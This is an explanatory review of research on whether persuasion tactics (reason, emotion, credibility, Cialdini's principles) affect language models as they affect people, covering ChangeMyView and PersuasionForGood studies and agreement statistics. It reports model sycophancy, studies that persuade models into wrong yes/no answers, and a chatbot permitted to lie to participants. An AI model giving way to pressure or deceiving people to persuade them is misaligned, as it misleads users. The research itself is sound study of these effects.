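# Whether the same persuasion tactics work on language models and on people

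## Persuasion tactics and how their effect is measured

Persuasion is communication meant to change what someone believes, prefers or does. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) narrows this, for experiments, to deliberate attempts to move a person's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a chosen direction. Social psychologists have studied how people are persuaded since the early twentieth century, and teachers of rhetoric since antiquity. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can both write persuasive messages and receive them. A model that has answered a question may change its answer after being shown an argument for the other side. Researchers call the sender of a persuasive message the persuader and the receiver the persuadee.

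A message urging people over fifty to have a flu vaccine could cite a lung specialist with twenty years' practice who recommends it. It could instead tell the story of a 54-year-old man who skipped the vaccine last autumn, spent nine days in intensive care and missed his daughter's wedding. Both versions make the same request, but the one that persuades people more may not be the one that persuades models more. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared eight models with users of an online debating forum and found that the models gave less weight to emotional appeals than people did, and more weight to signs of credibility.

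The difference between how models and people respond to persuasion matters because researchers and developers now use models in place of people. A model told to play a particular person is called a simulated user, and its fidelity is how closely its responses match that person's. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers can use simulated users to test a hypothesis cheaply before recruiting people, or to run social network experiments that would be impractical or unethical on a real network. Developers can also train a persuasive system on simulated users, rewarding it whenever it persuades one. If a leaflet that cites a doctor works better on models and one that tells a story works better on people, researchers who test the leaflets on models will choose the wrong one, and a system trained on models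 will learn to cite doctors.

### Three lists of tactics

A tactic is a recognisable way of persuading, such as citing an expert or saying that most people agree. The oldest list still in use is Aristotle's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, he held that a speech can persuade through the argument itself (logos), the listener's emotional state (pathos) or the speaker's character (ethos). In current research these have become the reason, emotional and credibility appeals. A figure for the hospital admissions that a vaccine prevents is a reason appeal, a story about a missed wedding is an emotional appeal, and a doctor who speaks from long practice makes a credibility appeal. The modern categories are wider than Aristotle's. By ethos he meant the character that a speaker shows in the speech, and he put witnesses, contracts and oaths among the "artless"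 means that a speaker finds ready-made. He might well have counted a quoted lung specialist as a witness. Chen and his co-authors, by contrast, count personal experience, professional expertise and references to authoritative sources all as ethos.

The social psychologist Robert Cialdini made a different list, of shortcuts people use when they have no time to weigh everything. He started with six and later added a seventh, unity, according to an interview with him by Paychex (2021). Brodie (2025) describes unity as favouring members of one's own group, and social proof as following others. The findings in the first five rows of the table below come from Influence at Work's *The Science of Persuasion*, a page in Cialdini's own voice that gives no sample sizes. The last two rows contain made-up example messages for the flu vaccine.

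| Principle | What people tend to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Follow credible experts | Physiotherapists who display their diplomas get more patients to do their exercises |
| Commitment | Stay consistent with earlier words and acts | Where homeowners had first put a small road-safety card in the window, four times as many would accept a large billboard on the lawn |
| Liking | Say yes to people they like | 90% of student negotiators who first looked for something in common reached a deal, against about 55% of those told to get down to business |
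| Reciprocity | Return favours | One mint with the bill raised tips by about 3%, two mints by 14% |
| Scarcity | Want what they may soon lose | Concorde ticket sales took off the day after British Airways announced the end of the service |
| Social proof | Do as others do | "Most people on your street have already had the vaccine." |
| Unity | Side with their own group | "I'm a nurse too, and I had mine on Monday." |

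The third list comes from real conversations. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired workers on a crowdsourcing site and asked one of each pair to persuade the other to donate part of the task payment to the charity Save the Children. They collected 1,017 dialogues, called PersuasionForGood, and four research assistants labelled the persuader's sentences in 300 of them. The scheme has seven appeals and three inquiries, which are questions that build rapport and help persuaders tailor what they say next.

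| Strategy | Example, shortened | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | Your donation could help many young children | 325 |
| Emotion appeal | Millions of Syrian children face violence every day | 237 |
| Credibility appeal | The charity is highly rated | 779 |
| Foot-in-the-door (a small request before a larger one) | Just a dollar a day feeds a child for a month | 134 |
| Self-modelling (the persuader sets an example) | I will match your donation | 150 |
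| Personal story | My brother and I gave up birthday gifts for charity | 91 |
| Donation information | The money comes straight out of your task payment | 362 |
| Source-related inquiry | Have you heard of Save the Children? | 167 |
| Task-related inquiry | What do you think of the charity? | 180 |
| Personal-related inquiry | Do you have kids? | 151 |

Another 1,737 sentences, such as greetings, used no strategy. *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020) later applied the same ten strategies to conversations between people and a chatbot. In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) give a longer list of 42 techniques, some of them manipulative or coercive.

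These lists partly overlap. Foot-in-the-door is a form of what Cialdini calls commitment, and the billboard story is an example of it. Credibility appeals cover much of what he calls authority. An offer to match a donation counts as self-modelling in the PersuasionForGood scheme, but it also works as reciprocity because the persuader offers something first. Scarcity has no counterpart in the donation dialogues. Neither Aristotle nor Cialdini has a category for plain information about how to donate. None of the three lists includes repetition, although repeating a statement tends to make people judge it truer (the illusory truth effect).

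One message can also fit several labels. Aristotle would call the patient's story in the flu leaflet pathos. In the PersuasionForGood scheme, it could be a personal story or an emotion appeal, which includes storytelling. If the patient tells it himself, it is also ethos under the rule that personal experience lends credibility. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that tells a depressed student that more than 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode and that demand for campus counselling has risen by 40%. The paper labels the first statement social proof and the second evidence, although both are statistics about other people. A claim that credibility appeals work on models therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition of credibility the researchers used.

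### Central and peripheral routes

Lists of tactics don't show when each one works. By the 1970s, psychologists had found that almost any feature of a message, even an expert source, helped in some studies, did nothing in others and backfired in the rest. The best-known explanation is the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of human psychology. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines elaboration as careful thought about the information relevant to an issue. People with both the motivation and the ability to think this way take the central route, where the quality of the arguments decides the outcome. People who lack either take the peripheral route and rely on cues, such as an expert's name, an attractive speaker or the length of a list. As the influence of arguments grows, the influence of cues shrinks. The theory also predicts that attitudes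 changed by the central route last longer, guide behaviour better and hold up better against counter-arguments.

*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) reports an earlier experiment that shows the trade-off. In it, 145 students at the University of Missouri heard a recording in favour of a compulsory final-year exam. Half of the students heard strong arguments and half heard weak ones. Half believed that the recording drew on a report by a commission under a Princeton professor, and half that it drew on the work of a high-school class. Half thought that the exam might start the next year, when it would affect them, and half that it might start in ten years. The table gives the average attitude in each group on a standardised scale, where higher means more favourable. A separate group of 18 students who heard no recording averaged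 −0.18.

| Message | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, expert source | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, expert source | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

Among students whom the exam would affect, strong arguments were on average about 1.1 points more persuasive than weak ones, and the expert was only 0.1 points more persuasive than the school class. With the exam ten years off, the gaps were 0.3 for the arguments and 0.7 for the source. So whether experts persuade people depends on how much the audience cares.

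Whether a feature of a message is an argument or a cue also depends on the reader. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement that shows riders in a mountain landscape above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. For a teenage smoker who wants to look tough, the scenery may itself be an argument. An older non-smoker may merely find it pleasant, and a teenage non-smoker may be impressed that there are twenty reasons without reading any. The same problem arose in earlier work by Chaiken (1980), who compared the effects of the number of arguments and the speaker's likability. She found that the arguments had more influence on involved readers and the speaker had more influence on uninvolved ones. Petty and colleagues objected that a reader can count arguments without weighing them, so the number of arguments may itself be a cue. In their own recordings, they fixed the number at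 eight and varied only the quality.

*Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, Stiff's doctoral thesis, describes limitations of the theory and favours a rival account based on Daniel Kahneman's work on attention. Applying the theory to language models raises further doubts. The arguments in the Missouri experiment were classed as "strong" because they had drawn favourable thoughts from people in a pretest, and a model might not sort them the same way. Personal relevance worked by motivating the students, but a language model does not have to take the exam. The distinction between arguments and cues is still useful for models, since researchers can test whether changing the source alters a model's answer when the arguments stay the same. But if a model responds to an expert's name, that does not show that it is lazy or uninterested, as a student might be.

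### Writing a tactic into a message, or finding it there

The Missouri experiment is an example of a manipulated tactic. The researchers wrote messages that differed in one respect and assigned them at random, so that respect is the likely cause of any difference in attitudes. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, apply this method to models. Their messages use repetition, logic, credibility or emotion to argue for the wrong answer to a yes/no question. The three researchers then vary each of these by adding, for instance, a note that the speaker is "one of us" or holds a supervisory role.

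An experimental manipulation seldom changes only the tactic it is meant to test. The strong Missouri arguments relied on statistics and the weak ones on quotations and personal opinion, so argument quality varied with the type of evidence. Huang and his co-authors had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite messages to be more polite or to include statistics, which also changed other features of the messages. A human annotator rated a sample of the messages 4.38 out of 5 on average, but noticed off-topic emotional appeals and statistics that contradicted each other.

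The other method labels the tactics in existing messages. Chen and colleagues took their messages from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. They paired 3,016 replies that had earned a delta with 3,016 that had not, each pair under the same post, and had GPT-5.1 mark every reply for logos, pathos and ethos. The great advantage of such data is that it records real arguments and real changes of mind.

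A drawback of studying real replies is that they often combine tactics. Only 42% of the replies relied on a single mode, and nearly all of those used logos. Pathos alone made up 1.0% and ethos alone 0.2%, or about a dozen of the six thousand replies, which is far too few for a firm estimate. Replies that combined all three modes did best, but they were probably long, and length was itself the strongest predictor of success.

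Labels can also mislead about cause. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) scored persuasive conversations for the three modes and compared the scores with how much people had changed their views. People changed their views less in conversations that scored higher on ethos, both among the paper's own 32 participants and in an older set of 750 debates. Alongside the Missouri result, this might mean that credentials put people off in conversation. But persuaders might equally fall back on credentials when their arguments are failing, and labelled data alone cannot show which explanation is right.

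The labels may also be wrong. On a sample of chatbot replies, Poungpeth and her co-authors found that their two expert annotators agreed well when all judgements were pooled, but noticeably less well when each of the 40 techniques counted equally, as would happen if they disagreed about the rare ones. Labels also measure how often a technique is used, not its effect. The same study found a logical appeal in 69% of chatbot turns and 23% of human comments on the same topics, which is informative about how models write but doesn't show whether the appeals persuaded anyone.

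### Four outcomes

Studies of persuasion use at least four yardsticks, and a tactic can do well on one and badly on another.

Belief shift is the stated belief after a message minus the stated belief before it, with movement towards the persuader's position counted as positive. Pohl and colleagues asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their stance on three topics (a universal basic income, penalty shoot-outs in football and weight-loss drugs), showed them three Reddit comments on each, and asked again. On a five-point scale, someone who goes from "disagree" (2) to "agree" (4) after reading comments in favour has a belief shift of +2. The researchers then had models simulate each participant. GPT-5-Mini's average final stance was within about 0.01 points of the human average, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Its final stances for individual participants were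 off by 0.82 points on average. People mostly kept their stance and sometimes changed it a good deal, whereas models made many small changes.

A ChangeMyView delta is a coarser measure of the same thing. Only the original poster awards it, and it has no degrees. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes between fully reversing an opinion, qualifying it, and merely conceding a good point, and warns that the delta almost certainly misses smaller shifts.

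Choice is which option the persuadee picks, such as a product or a candidate. It can change even if beliefs do not. For example, a shopper may think two kettles are equally good but buy the one with the "bestseller" badge.

Compliance means doing what the persuader asks. In PersuasionForGood, 545 of the 1,017 persuadees (54%) agreed to donate from their earnings. That is a more demanding test than marking an answer on a scale, but it is weak evidence of what they believed, because some may have given out of politeness or because the other person had just promised to donate. Most of the examples for Cialdini's principles, such as tips, billboards and physiotherapy exercises, also measure compliance.

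Rated persuasiveness is a judgement about the message, usually how convincing it seems. It is common because it is easy to collect. Muir and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which perceived and actual effectiveness correlated at 0.42, which means that ratings account for roughly 18% of the variation in actual effect. Ratings are therefore a useful indication of a message's effect but a poor substitute for measuring it; for example, a reader can find the patient's story gripping and still skip the vaccine.

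Some studies of models don't fit neatly into one of these categories. In the ChangeMyView comparison, the models read the post and the reply, then judged whether the reply would change the poster's view, either in the role of the poster or as an outside observer. They did not state a belief before and after reading. The study therefore compares people's acknowledged changes of mind with something closer to a rating from the models.

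### What a model's belief is

In these experiments, "belief" means an answer that the model gives within one context window, which is the text (instructions, conversation so far and current question) it can process at once. Language models may not have beliefs in the sense that people do, but the experiments do not depend on whether they do.

A model may write a paragraph that rejects the persuader's argument and then give the persuader's answer when asked the question directly. After each persuasive turn, Huang and colleagues therefore ask the original question separately, allow only "yes" or "no", and record which word the model gives the higher probability. They ignore the model's reply to the persuader, and they leave this check out of the conversation so that it cannot influence later turns. They count a belief shift only when the answer changes from right to wrong. A model whose confidence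 in the right answer falls from near-certainty to 51% is not counted, and neither is one that was wrong from the start.

Any change in a model's position ends with the conversation, because the conversation doesn't alter the model's parameters. Some products save notes from old conversations and insert them into new ones, but that only puts the persuasive material back into the context window. So the lasting change that Petty and Cacioppo associate with the central route to persuasion has no direct equivalent in a language model.

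It also matters whose belief the model is stating. In the yes/no experiments the model gives its own answer. In the ChangeMyView experiment it states a stranger's opinion, and in the British study it received a participant's demographic details, personality scores and starting stance. When the models in the British study had to make up the starting stance from the other details, they failed to predict where people ended up. Results for a model answering as itself may therefore not carry over to the same model playing a user.

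### Two measures of agreement

Suppose that people and a model each judge whether ten replies would change a reader's mind. People say yes to five and no to five. The model says yes to four of the people's five and also to two of the replies that people rejected. The two sides agree on seven out of ten, which sounds respectable, but some of that agreement would occur by luck. Since people say yes half the time and the model says yes 60% of the time, chance alone would produce agreement of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

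kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which matters most when one answer is much more common than the others. If nine in ten replies fail, a model that labels every reply a failure agrees with people 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

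*Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) tested whether different models score the same text alike for six persuasion strategies. It measured agreement with a variant of kappa that gives credit for near misses. By a common convention, kappa values up to 0.2 count as slight agreement, 0.2 to 0.4 as fair and 0.4 to 0.6 as moderate. Of 36 comparisons, 21 showed fair agreement, 14 moderate and one slight, so tactic labels from different models are far from interchangeable.

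In the ChangeMyView comparison, exactly half of the replies had earned a delta, so chance agreement is 0.5 whatever the model does, and kappa is one minus twice the error rate. The best of the eight models got 41.1% of its judgements wrong, which gives the reported kappa of 0.178. Kappa does not measure the direction of the errors, which can differ between models with similar error rates, such as GLM-4.7 (44%) and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite (46%). GLM-4.7 mostly rejected replies that had persuaded people, so as a simulated user it would be too hard to persuade. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite mostly accepted replies that had not persuaded people, so it would be too easy to persuade.

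The usual measure for comparing rankings is Kendall's tau, which compares items two at a time. Suppose people rank three messages A, B, C from most to least convincing, and a model ranks them A, C, B. Of the three pairs, the two rankings agree on A over B and A over C but disagree about B and C. Tau is the number of pairs in agreement minus the number in disagreement, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average near 0. Each British participant ranked only three comments per topic, and with three items tau can take just four values (1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1). A single ranking is therefore very weak evidence, and only an average over many people is informative.

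## Reason, emotion and credibility in the same arguments

Chen and colleagues compared how people and models responded to the same replies from ChangeMyView, and concluded that models undervalue emotion and overvalue credibility. Their data give some support to the claim about emotion, though less than the published percentages suggest. The claim about credibility depends on how the researchers worded the question.

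### The replies and the question

For *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues collected ChangeMyView discussions from January 2013 to August 2015. From these, Chen and colleagues took replies that answered the original post directly and earned a delta without further discussion. They paired each one with an unsuccessful reply chosen at random from the same post. This gave them 3,016 pairs from 2,262 posts.

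The pairing holds the topic and the poster constant, but the replies can still differ in more than their text. In discussions that attracted at least ten challengers, Tan and colleagues found that the first two were about three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. A model given only the post and the reply can't take this order into account. Some replies counted as failures may also have started a longer exchange that did change the poster's mind.

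Each model read one reply at a time and was not told that the replies came in pairs. In the main version of the experiment, the instructions told the model to act as the post's author and say whether the reply had changed its view. It had to answer yes if the original claim no longer fully represented its view, whether that view had completely reversed or substantially shifted, and explain its answer. When the researchers repeated the whole experiment three times, seven of the models were fairly consistent, but MiniMax-M2.5 gave the same answer all three times for only 58.5% of the replies.

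### Agreement with posters and among models

Agreement with the posters was poor. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5.

The models also erred in different directions. Chen and colleagues call a model resistant if it mostly rejects replies that worked on people, and receptive if it mostly accepts replies that did not. GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7 and Qwen2.5-72B were resistant. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5.5 and Qwen2.5-32B were receptive. The two Qwen models come from the same developer and generation, so a model's family does not determine the direction of its errors. The table shows the most resistant model, the most receptive model, and MiniMax-M2.5, whose errors were split almost evenly between the two types.

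| Model | Successful replies it rejected | Unsuccessful replies it accepted | Share of all replies it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 62% | 27% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 43% | 44% | 50% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 16% | 75% | 80% |

"Resistant" is relative here, because half of the replies in the sample had succeeded, and success is much rarer on the forum itself. Tan and colleagues found that about 70% of active discussions ended without a single delta, although a typical discussion had more than fifty replies. If one direct reply in twenty succeeded, GLM-4.7, the most resistant model in the study, would accept about 27% of all replies (0.95 × 27% + 0.05 × 38%), more than five times as many as the posters did.

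The models agreed with each other more than any of them agreed with people. Kappa between pairs of models ran from 0.190 to 0.548, so even the least similar pair agreed more than GPT-5.5 did with the posters. That pair was GLM-4.7 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, the two extremes in the table, and their kappa understates how much they have in common. GLM-4.7 accepted 33% of replies and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted 80%, and with rates that far apart, kappa cannot rise above about 0.22. The published rates imply that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted roughly 97% of the replies that GLM-4.7 accepted, compared with the 80% expected by chance. The two models seem to have ranked the replies in much the same order but set different thresholds for accepting them.

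Chen and colleagues take the agreement among models as a sign that models share a way of judging arguments that people do not. But a low kappa with posters could also mean that anyone would struggle to predict what will change a stranger's mind. Hidey and McKeown (2018), in *Persuasive Influence Detection*, tested how well people can predict this. They showed crowd workers 200 ChangeMyView discussions, each with one argument that had worked and one that had not, and asked whether the poster would find each argument convincing. The workers had to spend at least five minutes on each discussion and justify their answers. Their majority verdict was right 57.14% of the time, which in a balanced sample gives a kappa of about 0.14, well inside the models' range. When asked which of the two arguments was better, they were right 54.84% of the time.

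The comparison is rough, since the workers saw everything a challenger had written in the exchange and the models saw only the opening reply. Even so, it suggests that models predict posters' reactions about as badly as human strangers do. Those reactions are partly predictable, since a neural network that Hidey and McKeown trained on thousands of these discussions got 63% of the single verdicts and 72% of the pairs right. In a similar test by Tan and colleagues, choosing the longer of two opening replies was right about 60% of the time. To show that models judge arguments in their own way, researchers would need to know how well human outsiders agree with each other and with the models, which the posters' deltas don't measure.

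### Success rates by appeal

The overall kappa doesn't show which appeals cause the disagreement, so Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.1's labels for the three appeals to find out. They adapted the definitions from *Analyzing the Semantic Types of Claims and Premises*, in which Hidey, Musi and colleagues labelled individual premises, the statements offered in support of a claim. A whole reply contains many premises, and on a debating forum at least one of them is nearly always a reason, which is why so few replies use emotion or credibility alone.

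For each set of appeals, the table compares how often replies persuaded the poster with how often the eight models accepted them on average. The numbers of replies were calculated from the published percentages. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying success rates that fit the human data reasonably well.

| Appeals in the reply | Replies | People | Models | Interval for people |
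|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion alone | 60 | 41.67% | 24.34% | 30% to 54% |
| Credibility alone | 13 | 30.77% | 29.65% | 13% to 58% |
| Emotion and credibility | about 90 | 42.86% | 49.08% | 33% to 53% |
| All three | about 920 | 57.08% | 65.93% | 54% to 60% |

The human percentages average 50% by design, so only the differences between rows are informative, and no percentage is the chance that a reply will succeed on the forum. Estimating that chance requires odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A rate of 57.08% in a balanced sample means odds of 1.33, which is 33% higher than the average odds of 1. If one reply in twenty succeeded overall, replies with all three appeals would succeed about 6.5% of the time, those with emotion alone 3.6%, and those with credibility alone 2.3%. The design does not fix the models' average, because the models judged each reply separately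 and could have accepted all of them or none.

The row for credibility alone is close to worthless because it rests on thirteen replies. Four of them succeeded, and two more successes would have raised the human rate from 31% to 46%. Labelling errors add to the uncertainty. Two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 100 replies. Their kappa with each other was 0.66, and GPT-5.1's kappa with them was 0.57 and 0.74. That is decent agreement for common labels, but if GPT-5.1 had missed a reason appeal in one reply in a thousand, those errors could account for six of the thirteen replies.

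The row for emotion alone gives stronger evidence of a difference. Twenty-five of the sixty replies had persuaded people, while an average model accepted about fifteen, a gap of 17 percentage points. A rough 95% interval for the gap, treating the average of the eight models as a single judge, runs from 1 to 34 points. So models probably do accept these replies less often than people do, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. The published gap may well be too large, because it is the widest among seven combinations, and the widest of several noisy gaps tends to be an overestimate.

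The cause of the gap is also unclear. Unlike most other replies, those that use emotion alone contain no argument. Models might give emotion little weight, or they might not change a stated view without being given a reason. A better test would be to add emotion to a reply that already contains an argument. The study has plenty of replies to compare, since 25.8% combined reason with emotion and 40.9% used reason alone, but their writers chose these approaches to suit different topics and probably wrote replies of different lengths.

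The row for all three appeals covers about 920 replies, too many for sampling error to explain why models accepted them more often (66%) than people did. Chen and colleagues interpret this row, together with the one for emotion and credibility, as a sign that models give credibility too much weight. But a reply with all three appeals has many other qualities that could make it persuasive. A model that accepts most replies will also exceed the human rate in almost every row, regardless of how much weight it gives to expertise.

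### Playing the poster or watching

The researchers repeated the experiment with the same posts, replies and definition of a changed view, changing only the model's role from the poster to an impartial observer. The model now had to predict whether the reply had changed the poster's mind.

All eight models became harder to convince, and all now counted as resistant. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite went from accepting 80% of the replies to accepting 20%, and reversed its verdict on 59% of them. It became no more accurate, misjudging about 46% of the replies as the poster and 47% as the observer. GLM-4.7, which had been resistant from the start, changed its verdict on only 10%.

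The change of role also greatly weakens the case about credibility. The models' acceptance rate for replies containing a reason appeal fell by 23.5 to 26.0 points, depending on the combination of appeals. That would take the rate for replies with all three appeals from 66% to between 40% and 42%, well below the 57% for people. The rate for replies that combined emotion and credibility without reasons fell less, but it also ended up below the human rate. A researcher who ran only the observer version would have concluded that models give such replies too little weight.

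The result for emotion is more reliable. A model's overall leniency can make any single acceptance rate higher or lower than the human one, so it is more informative to compare two kinds of reply within each audience, which does not depend on leniency. People accepted replies with all three appeals 15 points more often than replies with emotion alone. The difference was larger for models, at 42 points when they played the poster and between 30 and 38 when they played observers. This comparison is also limited by the number of emotional replies, which was sixty.

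Chen and colleagues attribute the shift to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whoever is talking to them. A model that plays the poster is under pressure to give way to the challenger, while a model that plays an observer is not. They note that people show the opposite pattern. People think that persuasive messages influence others more than themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect.

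A simpler possible explanation is that the observer was answering a different question, to which "no" is usually the right answer. Anyone who knows the forum would expect most replies to fail, and the observer couldn't tell from the instructions that half of these had succeeded. A model that mostly predicted failure would therefore seem hard to persuade in this balanced sample, even though the same predictions would be reasonable on the real forum. The experiment can't separate this explanation from sycophancy. Either way, a researcher who uses simulated users to estimate how many people a message will persuade can get very different totals from the same model by changing a few words of the instructions.

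### Length, links and new content

Some of the clearest differences between people and models involve features other than the three classical appeals. Chen and colleagues measured nine features of the posts and replies. For each audience, they fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of persuasion change with each feature when the others stay the same. An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature goes with more persuasion, and one below 1 means less. The table leaves out definitive words such as "certainly" in the post, which went with less persuasion for both audiences.

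| Feature | People | Models playing the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Reply contains a link | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply uses words that are not in the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Reply uses definitive words | 1.07 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |
| Reply uses lists or bullet points | 1.06 (borderline) | 1.05 |
| Reply uses "we" and "our" | 1.03 (no clear effect) | 0.90 |
| Longer post | 0.95 | 0.83 |
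| Post uses "I" and "my" | 0.99 (no clear effect) | 1.16 |

Longer replies and replies with links are more persuasive to both people and models. The two audiences differ most in how they respond to new content in a reply. The researchers measured this as the share of words that differ between the post and the reply, excluding common words such as "the". People were more often persuaded by replies that used new words, and models by replies that kept to the poster's own words. The effects are modest. If the chance of success starts at 50%, an odds ratio of 1.15 raises it to about 53%, and one of 0.91 lowers it to about 48%.

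Longer replies naturally contain more new words, but length does not fully explain the human preference for new content. When Tan and colleagues cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one, successful replies still shared fewer content words with the post, and links were still associated with success. No comparable check exists for the models, although the regression adjusts for length.

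If the models' preference for familiar wording is real, anyone testing messages on simulated users may choose ones that work less well on people. For example, a post might say that a city should not build cycle lanes because they slow down cars. One reply might argue at length about car journey times, and another might bring up children who could cycle to school alone. The regression suggests that models would lean towards the first reply and people towards the second.

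Some of the other contrasts in the table are weaker than they look. The odds ratios for formatting are nearly identical for people and models, although Chen and colleagues describe it as a feature that matters only to models. Small effects are easier to detect in the model regression because it pools eight models' verdicts on every reply, which gives it eight times as much data. The contrast for "we" and "our" is more convincing because the odds ratios differ. In a further regression with forty overlapping features, none reached statistical significance for people, which illustrates how hard it is to isolate any one feature of a natural argument.

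Longer posts made both audiences harder to persuade, but the effect on models was more than three times as strong on the regression's logarithmic scale. Models were also easier to persuade when the post was full of "I" and "my", which had no visible effect on people. The researchers suggest that models may treat "I feel that" as a sign of a weakly held opinion. When the models took the observer's role, most of these odds ratios moved closer to the human ones, and the effect of post length shrank the most, but the effect of "I" and "my" grew stronger.

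As a further check, the researchers had GPT-5.1 read each model's explanation and score from 0 to 100 how far that model's view had moved. The five strongest features pointed the same way as before. The researchers also sorted the posts into claims of fact (28%), judgements of value (45%) and proposals for action (27%). Agreement between models and people was about the same for all three, so the disagreement does not come only from one type of post, such as moral questions.

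### Emotion and credibility in other human data

Other studies suggest that people's responses to the same appeals are less well understood than the comparison between people and models assumes.

*Change My View?* analyses the same forum with different labels. A language model proposed more than 1,700 names for the strategies it found in replies, and the researchers merged them into ten categories. They then estimated how each category affected the odds of a delta, using a regression that also included a model's forecast for the discussion. Conceding a point more than doubled the odds (a ratio of 2.4), and showing empathy raised them by about half (1.5). Credibility (1.07) and emotional appeals (1.02) had no detectable effect. The odds were slightly lower for replies that used logical reasoning (0.85) and clearly lower for those that attacked the poster's assumptions (0.69). These ratios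 are not simple averages, because the regression lets each effect vary with the forecast.

Much of the difference between this result and the success rates above, in which replies that appealed to emotion alone did somewhat worse than average, comes from how the studies define emotional appeals. *Change My View?* includes personal attacks and rhetorical questions in that category and puts expressions of empathy in a separate one. Chen and colleagues group fear, sympathy, empathy and the reader's sense of identification together. If empathy helps and personal attacks don't, the measured effect of emotion will depend on how much of each the category includes. Tan and colleagues add that successful replies on the forum used calmer words than unsuccessful ones, especially at the beginning, so warmth can help a reply even when emotional intensity hurts it.

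The role of credibility is even less settled. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, which also builds simulated persuadees, GPT-5 argued with people over four turns about statements such as "Social media are making people stupid". Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of the model's messages and at the end. GPT-5.1 then scored every message for reason, emotion and credibility, with 0 for absent, 1 for somewhat present and 2 for dominant. The researchers averaged these scores over each conversation and related them to the participant's belief shift, controlling for starting belief.

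The evidence for the link between credibility and smaller belief shifts is not strong in either sample. Among the 32 participants, a conversation one standard deviation higher on credibility went with a belief shift about 10 points smaller (p = 0.048), and in the 750 older debates the association was also negative (p = 0.031). Neither sample gave a clear result for emotion or reason. A p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence when a study tests three appeals at once, and 32 people are very few for a regression with four predictors. The researchers call the finding exploratory, and the best reason to take it seriously is that the association was negative in two separate samples.

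In a further group of 84 people, who all discussed the statement about social media, 44 hardly changed their beliefs, while the other 40 shifted a long way early on and then drifted partly back. People whose conversations scored higher on emotion were more likely to be among those who shifted (p = 0.043), and credibility made no clear difference. This is the only one of the three groups in which emotion mattered, and the analysis compared these two patterns rather than how far each person moved.

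These findings do not show that people dislike experts. The scoring instructions count a message as a credibility appeal when speakers promote their own standing, such as by mentioning years of professional experience, and mostly exclude references to other people's expertise. Chen and colleagues count both. In the GPT-5 conversations, the speaker was a chatbot whose instructions allowed it to lie, so any claim to personal experience was false. People might well react differently to a chatbot that promotes its own credentials than to a forum user who links to a medical journal. Experiments that change only the source or the framing can test this.

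### How little tactic labels explain

Even a reliable difference between appeals might account for only a small part of who is persuaded. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) measured the size of that part for donations in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, an LREC 2026 workshop paper. They used the whole PersuasionForGood collection, not just the 300 dialogues that Wang and colleagues had labelled by hand. They had three open-weight models label all 10,600 of the persuaders' turns, using a longer list of 41 strategies in 11 categories.

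Knowing which categories a persuader had used was of almost no help in predicting a donation. None of the 11 categories, which include emotional influence, authority and rational appeals, had a significant association with donating once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They also put the categories into one regression and computed a pseudo R², which measures how much better the regression fits the outcomes than a baseline that gives everyone the same chance of donating:

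pseudo R² = 1 − (log-likelihood with the categories / log-likelihood of the baseline)

The pseudo R² is 0 if the categories add nothing and 1 if they predict every donation perfectly. It was 0.015 with the main model's labels and between 0.011 and 0.016 across all three sets of labels. When the regression compares a dialogue that ended in a donation with one that did not, it ranks the successful one higher 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding how positive and how interested the persuadee sounded raised the pseudo R² to 0.082. That is still low, and sounding interested may be as much a result of good persuasion as a cause of donating.

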